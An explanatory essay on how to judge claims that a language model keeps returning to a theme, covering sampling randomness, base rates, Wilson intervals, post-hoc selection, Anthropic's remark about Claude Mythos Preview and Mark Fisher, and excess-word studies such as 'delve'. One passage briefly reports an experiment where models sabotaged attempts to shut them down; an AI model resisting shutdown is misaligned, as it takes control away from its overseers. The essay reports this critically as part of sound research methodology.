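# When a language model seems to keep returning to a theme: what the evidence can and cannot show

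## What it means to say that a model keeps returning to a theme

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by answering a question or finishing a story. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People who use one assistant a great deal often come to think that it has favorite subjects, because it overuses a word, gives the same name to character after character, or brings up a thinker nobody asked about. Developers report similar patterns. Anthropic notes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model raised the cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy.

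The claim that a model keeps returning to a theme can mean several things, and evidence that supports one of them may be useless for another. Part of the difficulty is that chance affects every word a model produces.

### How a model produces text

A language model computes a probability for every *token* (a word or word-fragment) that could come next, given the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's account of faults in its service in 2025, explains that before each draw the software drops the least likely tokens and keeps only those whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. Lowering another setting, the temperature, makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be drawn, while raising it gives the others more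 of a chance.

The same prompt gives different answers because the model samples new tokens on each run, and a small difference early on can grow. For example, if the third word of a story happens to be "keeper", the story will probably involve the sea. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went back to individual tokens in a finished text and let the model continue again from each. They found many "forking" tokens, including some punctuation marks, where sampling again led to a very different outcome. *Forking Fast* (2026), which builds on that work, reports that the likely outcome stays nearly steady over long stretches and then shifts suddenly, sometimes after a single token.

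Hardware also adds a little variation. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. The research group LMSYS explains in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and therefore the rounding, which can change the answer.

Answers sampled at random can still be nearly identical. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *The temperature parameter* (2026) shows a model's suggestions for an unconventional cat name, three at each of three temperatures. At the low and middle settings, all six answers are versions of "Sir Whiskerflame". This repetition shows only that the model's probability distribution is concentrated on one name, though someone who saw just those six answers might conclude that the model was fond of it.

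The probabilities depend on the model's training and its context. A model first learns from a very large body of text, then goes through *post-training*, which gives it the manner and habits of an assistant. The *context* is all the text available to the model as it writes, and it usually includes material the user never sees. Most assistants start from a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation. Anthropic's page *System prompts* gives one version for its own apps, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, but Anthropic does not publish the others. Memory features can add more text to the context. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, an answer can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Two people who type the same question may therefore give the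 model quite different contexts.

### Six claims about lighthouses

Suppose a user called Joan has had about sixty conversations with an assistant since the spring, and tells her friends that it keeps mentioning lighthouses. She has saved twenty of the conversations, and by her count five of those have a lighthouse in them.

Joan is invented, but the lighthouses have a real counterpart. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four current models write 20,000 stories in response to five bare requests such as "Write a story". The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories.

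Joan's remark could mean any of the following:

1. A lighthouse turned up.
2. Lighthouses turn up again and again.
3. They turn up more often than they would have anyway.
4. They are peculiar to this model.
5. They have a known cause.
6. They reveal something about what the model prefers, or about its inner states.

The transcript of one conversation is enough to establish that a lighthouse turned up, but it has to be complete, because a cropped screenshot can leave out Joan's earlier mention of the sea.

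Showing that a model keeps returning to a theme, such as lighthouses, requires evidence from separate conversations and a count of every conversation searched, including those where the theme is absent. Nine mentions of a lighthouse in one conversation are poor evidence of recurrence, because once the word is in the context, each further mention becomes more likely. A single output can also hide repetition. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes 100 GPT-4 continuations of the same Kafka story. Any one might strike a reader as fresh, but plot elements recurred many times across the set. The share of transcripts containing a theme is a better measure of recurrence than total mentions. In Hamilton and Mimno's stories, the name Elias appears in 26.5% of texts and Mara in 16.7%, yet Mara has about twice as many total mentions because the stories that contain her repeat her name far more.

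To say that lighthouses appear more than they should, Joan needs a *base rate*, which is how often the theme would appear anyway, given the same prompts and a suitable comparison writer or model. Hamilton and Mimno compared the models' stories with 272,600 that people had posted to a writing forum on Reddit, where 0.09% contained a lighthouse. The comparison is imperfect because the forum's writers answered many different prompts and the models were given almost none, but the gap is wide enough to allow for a good deal of mismatch.

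Most gaps are narrower, so the choice of comparison can decide the result. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues argued that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, from run to run and from model to model. They scored pairs of answers for similarity, treating 0.8 as a mark of convergence, and compared them with answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues used a stricter comparison, with pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. Those pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them pass 0.8, so a good part of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same question. That doesn't account for all of it, because the original pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often as the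 different-idea pairs. Neither team collected answers from people, so neither study shows how similar human answers to the same prompts would be.

Even a sound human base rate cannot show whether Joan's model differs from its competitors. To learn that, Joan would have to give other models the same prompts. In Hamilton and Mimno's stories, "lighthouse" makes up about 9,000 of every million words from Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 1,300 from GPT-5.4-Mini, with the other two models in between. Even the lowest of these rates is more than 200 times the rate in published novels, so all four models share the habit, but it is strongest in Claude Haiku 4.5. The name "Mara" is largely particular to GPT-5.4-Mini, which uses it over 10,000 times per million words, while each of the others uses it fewer than 100 times. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde,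 2026) reports both patterns on a larger scale, with 20 models writing in four languages. A handful of names recurs across models, but the exact mix depends on the model and the language.

Counting how often a theme recurs does not identify its cause. Hamilton and Mimno looked for a cause in OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is open to inspection. The eleven words that dominate the generated stories, "lighthouse" and "Elias" among them, were rare in the general training text. The post-training data contained 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 had at least one of the words. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this as an end-to-end attribution, which overstates the result. Hamilton and Mimno found the most likely source, but they did not retrain the model without those stories to see whether the words still recurred. They also only guess at why less than 4% of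 the stories should have so much influence, suggesting that post-training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the others. Removing the suspected cause is a much better test. For about a week in 2025, a server misconfiguration made some Claude models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and Anthropic ended the problem by reversing the change. A user who noticed the characters recurring would have been wrong to attribute them to the model's training.

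People most often claim more than their evidence supports when they make the last claim on the list, about preferences or inner states. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on research that describes AI failures in human terms, argues that claims about behaviour, its practical effects and its internal causes each need their own support. One of its examples is an experiment in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but later investigators traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

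In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, and set aside whether models are conscious or feel anything. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks, in random order, and required each model to choose one and start doing it. They also let models write about whatever they liked, had a machine compose questions that would call for that sort of writing, and mixed these with real questions that people had written on the website Quora. The models nearly always chose the questions based on their own writing. This is some evidence that what a model writes unprompted and what it chooses go together. But the study also found that models favour well-written questions, so they may have chosen the machine-written ones partly for their polish.

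A choice experiment of this kind can test whether a model prefers a particular theme, which frequency alone cannot show. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of overused names to avoid, the models concentrated on new names instead. This result fits a general tendency to settle on a few names better than it fits a particular preference for "Elara". Joan's lighthouses might reflect the same tendency.

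### Where five lighthouses might come from

A look through Joan's folder turns up several duller explanations.

One transcript is a bedtime story she asked for. Several models often put lighthouses in stories, so this is a habit common to models in general and not a sign of anything particular to hers. In another transcript, she was planning a walking holiday on the coast of Brittany, where any guide would mention lighthouses, so the theme came from her prompt.

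In the third conversation, the assistant advised her to be "a lighthouse, not a searchlight" at work. After the bedtime story, the memory feature had stored a note that her son loves lighthouses, which put the theme into the context of every later conversation that drew on the note. The advice looks unprovoked to anyone who doesn't know about the note, and outsiders would have trouble discovering it. OpenAI lists sources of personal information under some answers, but it warns that the list may be incomplete, and the list is not included when someone shares a conversation by link.

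The fourth transcript is a poem about a lamp burning over dark water, with no lighthouse in it. Joan counted it because by then she was looking for lighthouses, and loosening a definition tends to produce more matches. In Hamilton and Mimno's stories, 51.2% contain "lighthouse", 84% contain "light", and 98% contain at least one word from their longer list of 61. Researchers face the same problem when they sort transcripts with a *judge model*, a language model that labels or scores them. Gupta and colleagues re-scored one fixed set of outputs for misaligned behaviour and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which judge they used and whether they counted borderline scores.

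That leaves an email about a deadline that mentions a lighthouse in fog, which has no explanation and may not need one. The model draws its images from a large stock, and over sixty conversations at least one image is likely to come up more than once. Joan did not choose lighthouses in advance, and she would have noticed bridges or clocks just as readily. The relevant probability is therefore that of any image repeating, which is far higher than that of lighthouses repeating.

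Joan's folder may also exaggerate how often lighthouses appear, because she saved the conversations she found charming and may have found the lighthouses charming. They appear in five of the twenty saved conversations, or a quarter, but if the other forty contained none, the overall figure is 8%. Research on ape language had the same problem on a larger scale. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers reported that apes had learned to use human sign language. Summerfield and colleagues recount in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) how much of the case rested on anecdotes, without baselines or control conditions. The case collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace, who had begun as an enthusiast, documented every interaction between a chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers and analysed the whole record statistically.

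None of these explanations shows that Joan is wrong. Her model may well overuse lighthouses, but her five transcripts would look much the same if it didn't.

### A percentage of what?

Joan's figures of 25% and 8% can both be correct, because one covers the conversations she saved and the other covers everything she discussed with one assistant, with its memory switched on. Neither shows what the model does for other people. We can't tell whether two such figures conflict until we know which conversations each one covers.

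The same holds for research. Hamilton and Mimno's 51.2% is a share of the stories that four small models, combined, wrote in reply to five requests with almost no content. It can't be used to estimate how often lighthouses appear in response to other requests, such as for help with a spreadsheet. Because the models differ so much, the rate for any one of them may also be far from 51.2%. The models received the requests directly rather than through the companies' apps, so they did not have the system prompts and memories that are part of an ordinary user's conversation.

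Collecting more responses to the same requests does not remove this limit. In *New Report*, a summary of its statistical guidance, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is more uncertain because the questions are only a sample of that population. Hamilton and Mimno ran each of their five requests 1,000 times per model, which measures very precisely how those models respond to those requests. Five nearly identical requests are still a small sample of story-writing in general, although Hamilton and Mimno mention seeing similar behaviour with more complex requests.

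Anthropic warns that even its confident observations about Claude Mythos Preview's character come from "a particular context and interlocutor" and might not hold elsewhere. One of these observations, the remark about Mark Fisher, rests on "several" conversations. Anthropic does not say in how many conversations he could have come up but did not.

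## Mark Fisher in Claude Mythos Preview: a pattern seen in a few conversations

Mark Fisher, who died in 2017, was a British cultural theorist best known for *Capitalist Realism*, a short book about why people find it so hard to imagine an alternative to capitalism. In April 2026, Anthropic published a long report on testing with Claude Mythos Preview. Under the heading "A fondness for particular philosophers", Anthropic wrote that the model had raised Fisher in "several separate and unrelated conversations about philosophy". When asked for more about him, the model would answer with remarks like "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." Anthropic noted that Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher of mind, "also recurs".

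The report on the two philosophers is two short paragraphs long. Anthropic did not publish the conversations about Fisher, say how many there were, or compare the model with any other. In Joan's terms, the report claims that lighthouses keep turning up, under a heading that suggests a preference for them.

The paragraphs come from "Impressions", a section Anthropic was trying for the first time. Anthropic staff contributed outputs they found revealing, funny or otherwise interesting. The company asks readers to treat these observations as "illustrative", and not as evidence for or against the formal tests in the rest of the document. It says they do not necessarily reflect "robust or generalizable characteristics" of the model.

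A day after publication, Anthropic also removed a quotation from the part of the section that contains the Fisher passage, because it had credited Mythos Preview with words that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The remark about Fisher stayed in, so the correction doesn't count against it directly. But it does show how easily people can lose track of which model wrote a good line when they pass it around, and a claim about one model's habits depends on knowing that.

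### How the remark became a finding

Within a week, *New AI Model Has a Taste for Philosophy* (2026), on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, had turned the observation into a ranking. It called Fisher and Nagel the model's "favorite" philosophers, meaning the ones it seems to bring up most. Anthropic had reported no such count, so nobody outside the company knows whether another philosopher, such as Plato, came up more often. The academic Mark Carrigan put the fondness in his headline, *Claude Mythos is particularly fond of Mark Fisher and Thomas Nagel*. He quoted the passage without Anthropic's warning and asked whether anyone had a plausible explanation yet.

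Other writers exaggerated the remark further. Andoor's *The Ghost in the Machine*, a post on a company blog, claimed that the model will mention Fisher whenever someone brings up philosophy. The post also misquoted the model as saying "I thought you'd ask about Fisher", which turns an expression of hope into a prediction. In July, The Canary's *Mark Fisher and Anthrophic's Agents of the Eerie* described the model as having a "particular affinity" for him.

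People also looked for causes. On the forum LessWrong, *eye you's shortform* took the "penchant" as given and noted that Fisher's prose sounds like Claude's, including a sentence built on repeated "not this but that" contrasts. Someone replied that the model might like Fisher because he happened to write the way Claude models later would. The idea is ingenious and testable, but nobody has measured the size of the pattern it is meant to explain.

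At least one retelling kept the caveat. *Section 7*, an online summary of the Impressions section, describes the observations as "illustrative (not evidential)". The writers who spoke of fondness were repeating a word from Anthropic's own heading. Most of them could not have checked the claim, because Anthropic had given the model only to a limited set of partner organisations for cybersecurity work.

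### How many conversations is "several"?

The word "several" in the published sentence fits both a high rate of mentions and a low one. Suppose it means four. If Anthropic's staff had 40 conversations about philosophy with the model, Fisher came up in 10% of them, which would be remarkably often. If they had 4,000, he came up in 0.1%, and it would be stranger if a well-read model never mentioned him.

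Even a full count leaves some uncertainty, because the model draws its words at random. A model that raises Fisher in 5% of philosophy conversations will do so in 10 out of every 200 on average, but one batch of 200 might contain 6 and the next 14. This spread is called *sampling variance*. Researchers usually allow for it with a *confidence interval*, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count.

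A count of zero is the easiest case to analyze. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that none of 200 conversations mentions Fisher is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. At a rate of 1.5% that chance is just under 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller. So 0 mentions in 200 conversations rules out rates above about 1.5%, at the conventional 95% confidence level, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives approximately the same limit. With only 20 conversations the limit rises to about 14%, so a user who has seen no mention of Fisher in 20 chats has very little evidence against the claim.

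For counts above zero, a good choice is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. It contains every rate *p* that satisfies

|observed share − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of conversations. The square root is the typical distance between the observed share and the true rate if the true rate is *p*, and 1.96 is the multiple that gives 95% confidence. For 10 mentions in 200 conversations, the interval runs from roughly 2.7% to 9.0%. A simpler textbook formula puts the observed share under the square root in place of *p*. That works well enough for large counts, but for 0 in 200 it gives an interval of no width at all, as if we could be certain that the model never mentions Fisher.

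If "several" means 4 in 40 conversations, the Wilson interval is about 4% to 23%. If it means 4 in 4,000, the interval is about 0.04% to 0.26%. The number of conversations searched matters most here, and it can't be calculated from the formula.

Elsewhere in the Impressions section, Anthropic does give counts. It showed several models the full text of Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants the models to behave, and asked for their views, collecting 25 responses for each condition. All 25 of Mythos Preview's endorsements included the point that there is something circular about asking a model to judge the document that shaped it, compared with 13 of 25 responses from Opus 4.6. The Wilson intervals are about 87% to 100% for Mythos Preview and 33% to 70% for Opus 4.6, so sampling variance is a poor explanation of the gap. Twenty-five responses per model were enough because the difference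 was large and Anthropic counted the responses from both models.

These intervals assume that the conversations are independent and resemble the ones we want to know about. Anthropic calls the Fisher conversations "separate and unrelated", which gives some support for independence. But if one employee interested in cultural theory held all of them, that person's way of asking might have led the model to bring up Fisher each time. More conversations with the same employee would narrow the interval without fixing this problem.

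### Choosing the thinker afterwards

A deeper difficulty, as with Joan's lighthouses, is that someone noticed Fisher while reading or holding a number of conversations, and nobody had chosen him in advance.

Suppose a model has no favourites among the 200 thinkers it draws on. Each has a 2% chance of appearing in any given conversation, independently of the others, so an average of four appear per conversation. In 20 conversations, a thinker named in advance, say Fisher, will appear in none with probability 66.8%, in one with probability 27.2%, in two with probability 5.3%, and in three or more with probability about 0.7%. If we had chosen Fisher beforehand and he appeared in three conversations, we would have good reason to suspect that his true rate is above 2%.

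But each of the other 199 thinkers has the same 0.7% chance. The probability that none of the 200 reaches three is 0.993²⁰⁰, or about 24%. So there is about a 76% chance that at least one thinker will appear in three or more of the 20 conversations and look like a favourite.

Putting an interval around the rate for a name that came up often by chance doesn't help. For 3 in 20, the Wilson interval is about 5% to 36%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. The formula is sound for a thinker chosen beforehand, but this one was chosen because the count was unusually high.

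The figures in this example are invented, and real thinkers are neither equally likely to come up nor independent. A conversation that reaches Fisher has a fair chance of reaching Jacques Derrida too. Even so, the example shows how much choosing a theme after seeing the conversations can matter. However, the chance that any of the 200 thinkers appears in five or more of the 20 conversations is only about 0.8%, so a pattern that strong would rarely arise by chance even when we choose the theme late. A weaker pattern needs to be tested on new conversations. Once the first 20 have suggested Fisher, he is the only candidate in the next 20, so the 0.7% applies to him.

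Staff could have reported many quirks besides a recurring philosopher. In the same section, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was fond of the word "wedge" and the phrase "belt and suspenders", used Commonwealth spellings, and tended to wind up conversations earlier than people expected. Staff were also picking out what they found interesting, which favours some thinkers over others. If the model had kept bringing up Kant, probably nobody would have written it down. A critic of capitalism who keeps appearing in a large technology company's product makes a better story. *Why was Claude Mythos thinking about Mark Fisher?* (González Senosiain, 2026) calls the idea of Fisher inside the machine "almost too perfect".

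This can happen without anyone deliberately searching for a pattern. In their 2013 paper *The garden of forking paths*, the statistician Andrew Gelman and his colleague Eric Loken argued that researchers can run a single analysis, in good faith, and still get a misleading result, because they would have run a different analysis if the data had come out differently. One of their examples is Daryl Bem's experiments on extrasensory perception, in which students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. Bem reported success with erotic pictures. If the students had done better with the other pictures, or if only the women had done well, that could have counted as a success too. The Anthropic employee who noticed Fisher is in the same position. The problem arises even without a search through 200 names, as long as the employee was ready to notice whichever one came up.

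The best-known dispute over this problem concerns the Book of Genesis. In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg published *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis* in the journal *Statistical Science*. They searched the Hebrew text for words spelled out by letters at equal intervals, such as every tenth letter. They found that the names of famous rabbis, who lived long after the text was written, appeared unusually close to the dates of their birth or death. To test whether this could be chance, they repeatedly shuffled the dates among the rabbis at random and compared each shuffled pairing with the true one. They put the probability of getting such a close match by chance at about 2 in 100,000.

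Brendan McKay, Dror Bar-Natan, Maya Bar-Hillel and Gil Kalai replied in the same journal in 1999, in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*. They pointed out that the shuffling took the list of names as given, although there was room for choice in compiling it. A medieval rabbi may have several names, titles and nicknames, each with more than one spelling, and somebody had to decide which to include. By making different choices of the same kind, McKay and his colleagues got a comparably impressive result from a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*.

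Anyone counting references to Fisher has to decide which terms to include. His name should count, but it is less clear whether "capitalist realism" should, because other people use the phrase too. "Hauntology" is a harder case, because Derrida coined the word and Fisher made it popular. Someone also has to decide which conversations are "about philosophy" and which are "unrelated". A person who makes these decisions after seeing the transcripts can change the count considerably without being dishonest.

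### The evidence about Nagel

The evidence about Nagel looks firmer because Anthropic names two specific sources for it. The first is the preference test, in which, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview cited Nagel's 1974 essay "What is it like to be a bat?" to explain its "desire" to make an immersive artwork about how other animals sense the world. This sounds as if the model had thought of an art project and wanted to carry it out.

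According to the document, the researchers used a language model to generate 3,600 tasks. They then gave Mythos Preview the tasks in pairs, asked it to complete whichever it preferred, and ranked all the tasks by the results, as chess players are ranked by their games. In the example with Nagel, the model chose the art experience over a low-cost water filter and cited Nagel in its reasoning.

The experimenters supplied the art project, and they had probably done so before. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists some of the tasks that Opus 4 rated highest in a similar test. They include an immersive art installation that lets visitors experience "the sensory world of a non-human animal" and a guide to building a cheap, portable water filter. Both ideas were in Anthropic's materials nearly a year before the company described the installation as something Mythos Preview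 desired.

The model's choice is still informative, since it was offered a useful task and an imaginative one, took the imaginative one, and gave reasons. The mention of Nagel is much weaker evidence. His essay is about whether we could ever know what the world is like for a creature with different senses, so it is one of the first things a philosophically educated person would think of when given a task on that subject. Nagel fit the context, just as lighthouses fit Joan's walking holiday in Brittany. To show that Mythos Preview cites him more than it should, someone would have to give the same pair of tasks to other models and count how often each one cites him.

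Anthropic ran a similar check on its newer models' apparent interest in inventing languages by varying the task. Mythos Preview showed just as much interest in inventing new kinds of music, mathematics or ecosystems, but much less in writing a simple vocabulary list. The interest was in complexity and novelty, both of which inventing a language offers. The mentions of Nagel could likewise be a by-product of a broader tendency.

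In the test, tasks about AI introspection and phenomenology, the study of experience from the inside, were among the 20 that Mythos Preview rated highest. Anthropic's summaries for the three other models it tested do not mention such tasks. This is decent evidence that the model favours the subject Nagel wrote about, but it is weak evidence about Nagel himself and no evidence about Fisher.

Anthropic's second source is the model's activations, the large set of numbers its network produces as it processes each token. Researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, sometimes using a tool called an activation verbalizer, which turns them into words. With such tools, Anthropic found Nagel "surfacing" in the activations during conversations about consciousness and experience.

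Unlike transcripts, activations may reveal an association that is active in the model even when its reply doesn't mention it. If they do here, a politely phrased answer can't be the whole explanation. But the conversations were about consciousness, where we would again expect a link to Nagel, and Anthropic does not say how often he surfaced or whether David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, two other prominent philosophers of mind, surfaced just as often. Translating activations into words can also introduce errors. The finding would be much stronger if Nagel appeared during conversations about tax law, or appeared in Mythos Preview and not in Opus 4.6 when both were reading the same text. González Senosiain points out that Anthropic gives no evidence from inside the model for Fisher.

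### "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher"

The remark that made the story popular is also the hardest to interpret. It sounds like the model is reporting a wish it had before anyone asked the question.

The model wrote "I was hoping you'd ask", though, after somebody had asked about Fisher, when his name was already in the context. English speakers use this stock phrase to welcome a question, so a model trained to be a pleasant assistant could produce it without any earlier state that resembled hoping. González Senosiain compares it to the ritual weeping that the anthropologist Marcel Mauss described in 1921. Mauss held that the mourners' cries were conventional and obligatory, and that this did not make them insincere. Similarly, the fact that the phrase is conventional does not settle whether the model had such a state.

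Researchers could narrow the question by bringing up randomly chosen thinkers and asking the model to elaborate on each. If the model also says it was hoping to be asked about Hume and Hayek, the phrase is a polite habit and not evidence of a particular interest in Fisher. If it says this only about Fisher, that would be a real difference in behaviour and worth explaining, but it wouldn't be enough to show that the model wished to discuss him.

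In the document's section on model welfare, Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview "likely does not have reliable introspective access" to whatever experiences it may have. The model often says it is uncertain about its own experience, and the researchers investigated these remarks using influence functions, which estimate which training examples contributed most to an output. They often traced the remarks to training data about the character Anthropic wanted the model to have, including data about that uncertainty. So at least some of what the model says about itself resembles what it learned to say. Anthropic reports no such tracing for the Fisher remark.

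Asking the model to explain the pattern has the same problem. González Senosiain describes a September 2026 essay in *El País* for which the writer Isaac Marcet asked Claude Fable, a later, publicly available model, about the "obsession". Fable replied that it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so in a sense he was asking about its own tastes. But the observation concerned Mythos Preview, which came before both. Fable also suggested that the interest in Fisher was a "structural product of the corpus and training incentives". González Senosiain finds this the most suggestive explanation so far but does not accept it, because it is one more output from a model.

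If a question assumes that a model has an obsession, a fluent answer will tend to explain the obsession, whether or not there is one. Several answers that agree are not much stronger evidence than one. For another part of the Impressions section, Anthropic let copies of Mythos Preview read staff discussions about the model and describe its habits. The copies gave consistent accounts, but they were the same model reading the same messages, and Anthropic warned that the model tends to tell "overly crisp stories".

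Researchers can still use self-reports to find things to test. In the preference study, Mythos Preview described itself as drawn to philosophically engaging work that crosses disciplines, and this matched what the researchers found when they varied the tasks. The experiment made the self-description more credible. Researchers could run a similar test for Fisher by having the model choose between an essay on him and essays on comparable theorists. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly asked the company to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states, which is good advice even though the request is itself a model output.

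### The case for publishing anecdotes anyway

Anthropic had a fair reason for including Fisher. People usually learn what a new model is like by talking to it and sharing what they find. Since the public could not use Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected its own document to make up far more of what people knew about the model, so it wanted to include some informal observations too. Publishing only what it had measured would have left out much of what its staff had noticed.

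Anecdotes also prompt many measurements. In what Anthropic calls "anecdotal one-off testing", someone repeatedly sent the word "hi" to Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose replies became irritated and eventually ended in "[No response]". With Mythos Preview, Anthropic studied such conversations at scale for the first time. The model's replies usually sounded puzzled for about seven turns and then turned to some form of entertainment, often a long serial story. This continued for 50 to 100 turns before the replies shrank to an emoji or a "hi". The same section gives percentages for the topics that copies of the model settled on in 200 conversations with each other.

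As far as the public record shows, no one has done this for Fisher. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was an obvious place for a follow-up, but its table of contents lists no Impressions section. In October, González Senosiain was still working from the paragraph published in April. Anyone can now ask Fable philosophical questions and count the names it mentions. The result would be useful, but it would describe a successor. Even if Fable never mentioned Fisher, Mythos Preview could still have had a special interest in him. Anthropic is much better placed to settle the question, and could start by saying how many conversations about philosophy its staff had with Mythos Preview before April.

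## "Delve" and other overused words: measuring a habit against a baseline

Anthropic gave no figure for how often a model would normally mention Mark Fisher. Researchers have worked out a baseline for the verb "delve" from millions of documents, most written before ChatGPT existed.

In late March 2024, people began pointing out on social media that "delve" was appearing in scientific abstracts far more often than before. They suspected ChatGPT, and the word soon became a joke. At least four papers and posts from that year have titles beginning "Delving into". Juzek and Ward (2024) note in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* that OpenAI itself acknowledged in April that language models overuse certain words.

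Early claims were often vague about the comparison. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) cites a website's list of ChatGPT's ten most common words, based on 50,000 responses, with "explore" first and "delve" ninth. The list leaves out "the" and "of", so it must rely on some baseline, but the ranking alone doesn't show which one. In *The Guardian*, the journalist Alex Hern wrote that ChatGPT overused "delve" "compared to the internet at large". But most of the internet isn't scientific prose, so a word that is rare online can still be common in abstracts.

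### Excess words in 15 million abstracts

A better comparison is the same kind of writing from before ChatGPT. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) compares how often words appeared with the frequency expected from earlier years, using 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The method comes from studies that estimated the toll of the COVID-19 pandemic by comparing deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

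For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it at least once. They then extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 by two more years to get an expected share for 2024:

*q* = *p*₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(*p*₂₀₂₂ − *p*₂₀₂₁, 0)

They left out 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could already have affected it. For a word in decline, the "max" keeps the expected share flat instead of projecting a further fall, which makes the estimate of any excess more cautious. They compared the expected share *q* with the observed share *p* in two ways, as a ratio (*p*/*q*) and as a gap (*p* − *q*). If a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022, its expected share for 2024 is 1.6%. If it appeared in 3% that year, the ratio is about 1.9 and the gap is 1.4 percentage points.

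"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. Common words had the largest gaps in percentage points. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 points higher than expected, and the share containing "crucial" was 3.7 points higher.

Vocabulary changes every year, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the analysis for each year from 2013. Until 2019, no word had a gap of one point or more. There were up to 190 excess words a year during the pandemic, and 454 in 2024. Nearly all the pandemic words were about subject matter, such as "remdesivir", while 379 of the 2024 words were style words, two thirds of them verbs. The researchers sorted the words without seeing which year each came from. A new disease can explain a rush of papers about remdesivir, but a new discovery is unlikely to explain why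 biologists used "underscore" more often.

If models caused the rise, the gap also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts processed with a model. For "potential", the gap of 5.2 percentage points means at least 5.2% were. Kobak and colleagues found a higher minimum by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer style words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common ones gave 13.4%, so they put the minimum for 2024 at 13.5%.

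The true share is higher, because some abstracts that went through a model contain none of the chosen words, and others would have contained one anyway. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) corrects for the second problem. Suppose a share *β* of abstracts went through a model, and a share *m* of those contain the word. Then *p* = (1 − *β*)*q* + *βm*, which rearranges to *β* = (*p* − *q*)/(*m* − *q*). Nobody knows *m*, but it can't be more than 1, so *β* is at least (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts (*p*), against an expected 33% (*q*). The correction raises the minimum share from 17% to 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

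With a large enough set of words, almost every text that went through a model will contain at least one of them. The minimum is then close to the true share, and in simulations it was within two percentage points. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in a large open-access collection showed signs of a model's involvement by December 2025. A paper counts towards the 89% even if its authors used a model on only one section. In random passages of 255 words, the figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

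All these figures describe published papers, and a word can become more common in papers for reasons unrelated to models. To check whether ChatGPT favoured the same words, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and then write new abstracts from the summaries. They kept only words whose use had risen sharply in PubMed for no obvious reason and that were more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. They excluded "omicron" because the pandemic explained its rise, and "mash", which had risen tenfold, because ChatGPT was not known to overuse it. Twenty-one words met all the criteria, including "delve".

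### Why raw ratios and differences mislead

Kobak and colleagues needed both a ratio and a gap because ratios favour rare words and gaps favour common ones. In *Fightin' Words*, the political scientists Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed both problems when they looked for the words that separated Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion. Differences in frequency gave lists dominated by "to" for the Democrats and "the" for the Republicans. When they used ratios instead, the odds of using "baby" were 5.4 times higher for Republicans, which makes sense, but the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times higher.

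Chance causes both problems. Even with no real difference in habit, a very common word can differ by hundreds of uses between two samples, and a very rare one can go from one use to six. To correct for this, Monroe and colleagues add some information about how common each word usually is, then divide the size of each difference by its uncertainty.

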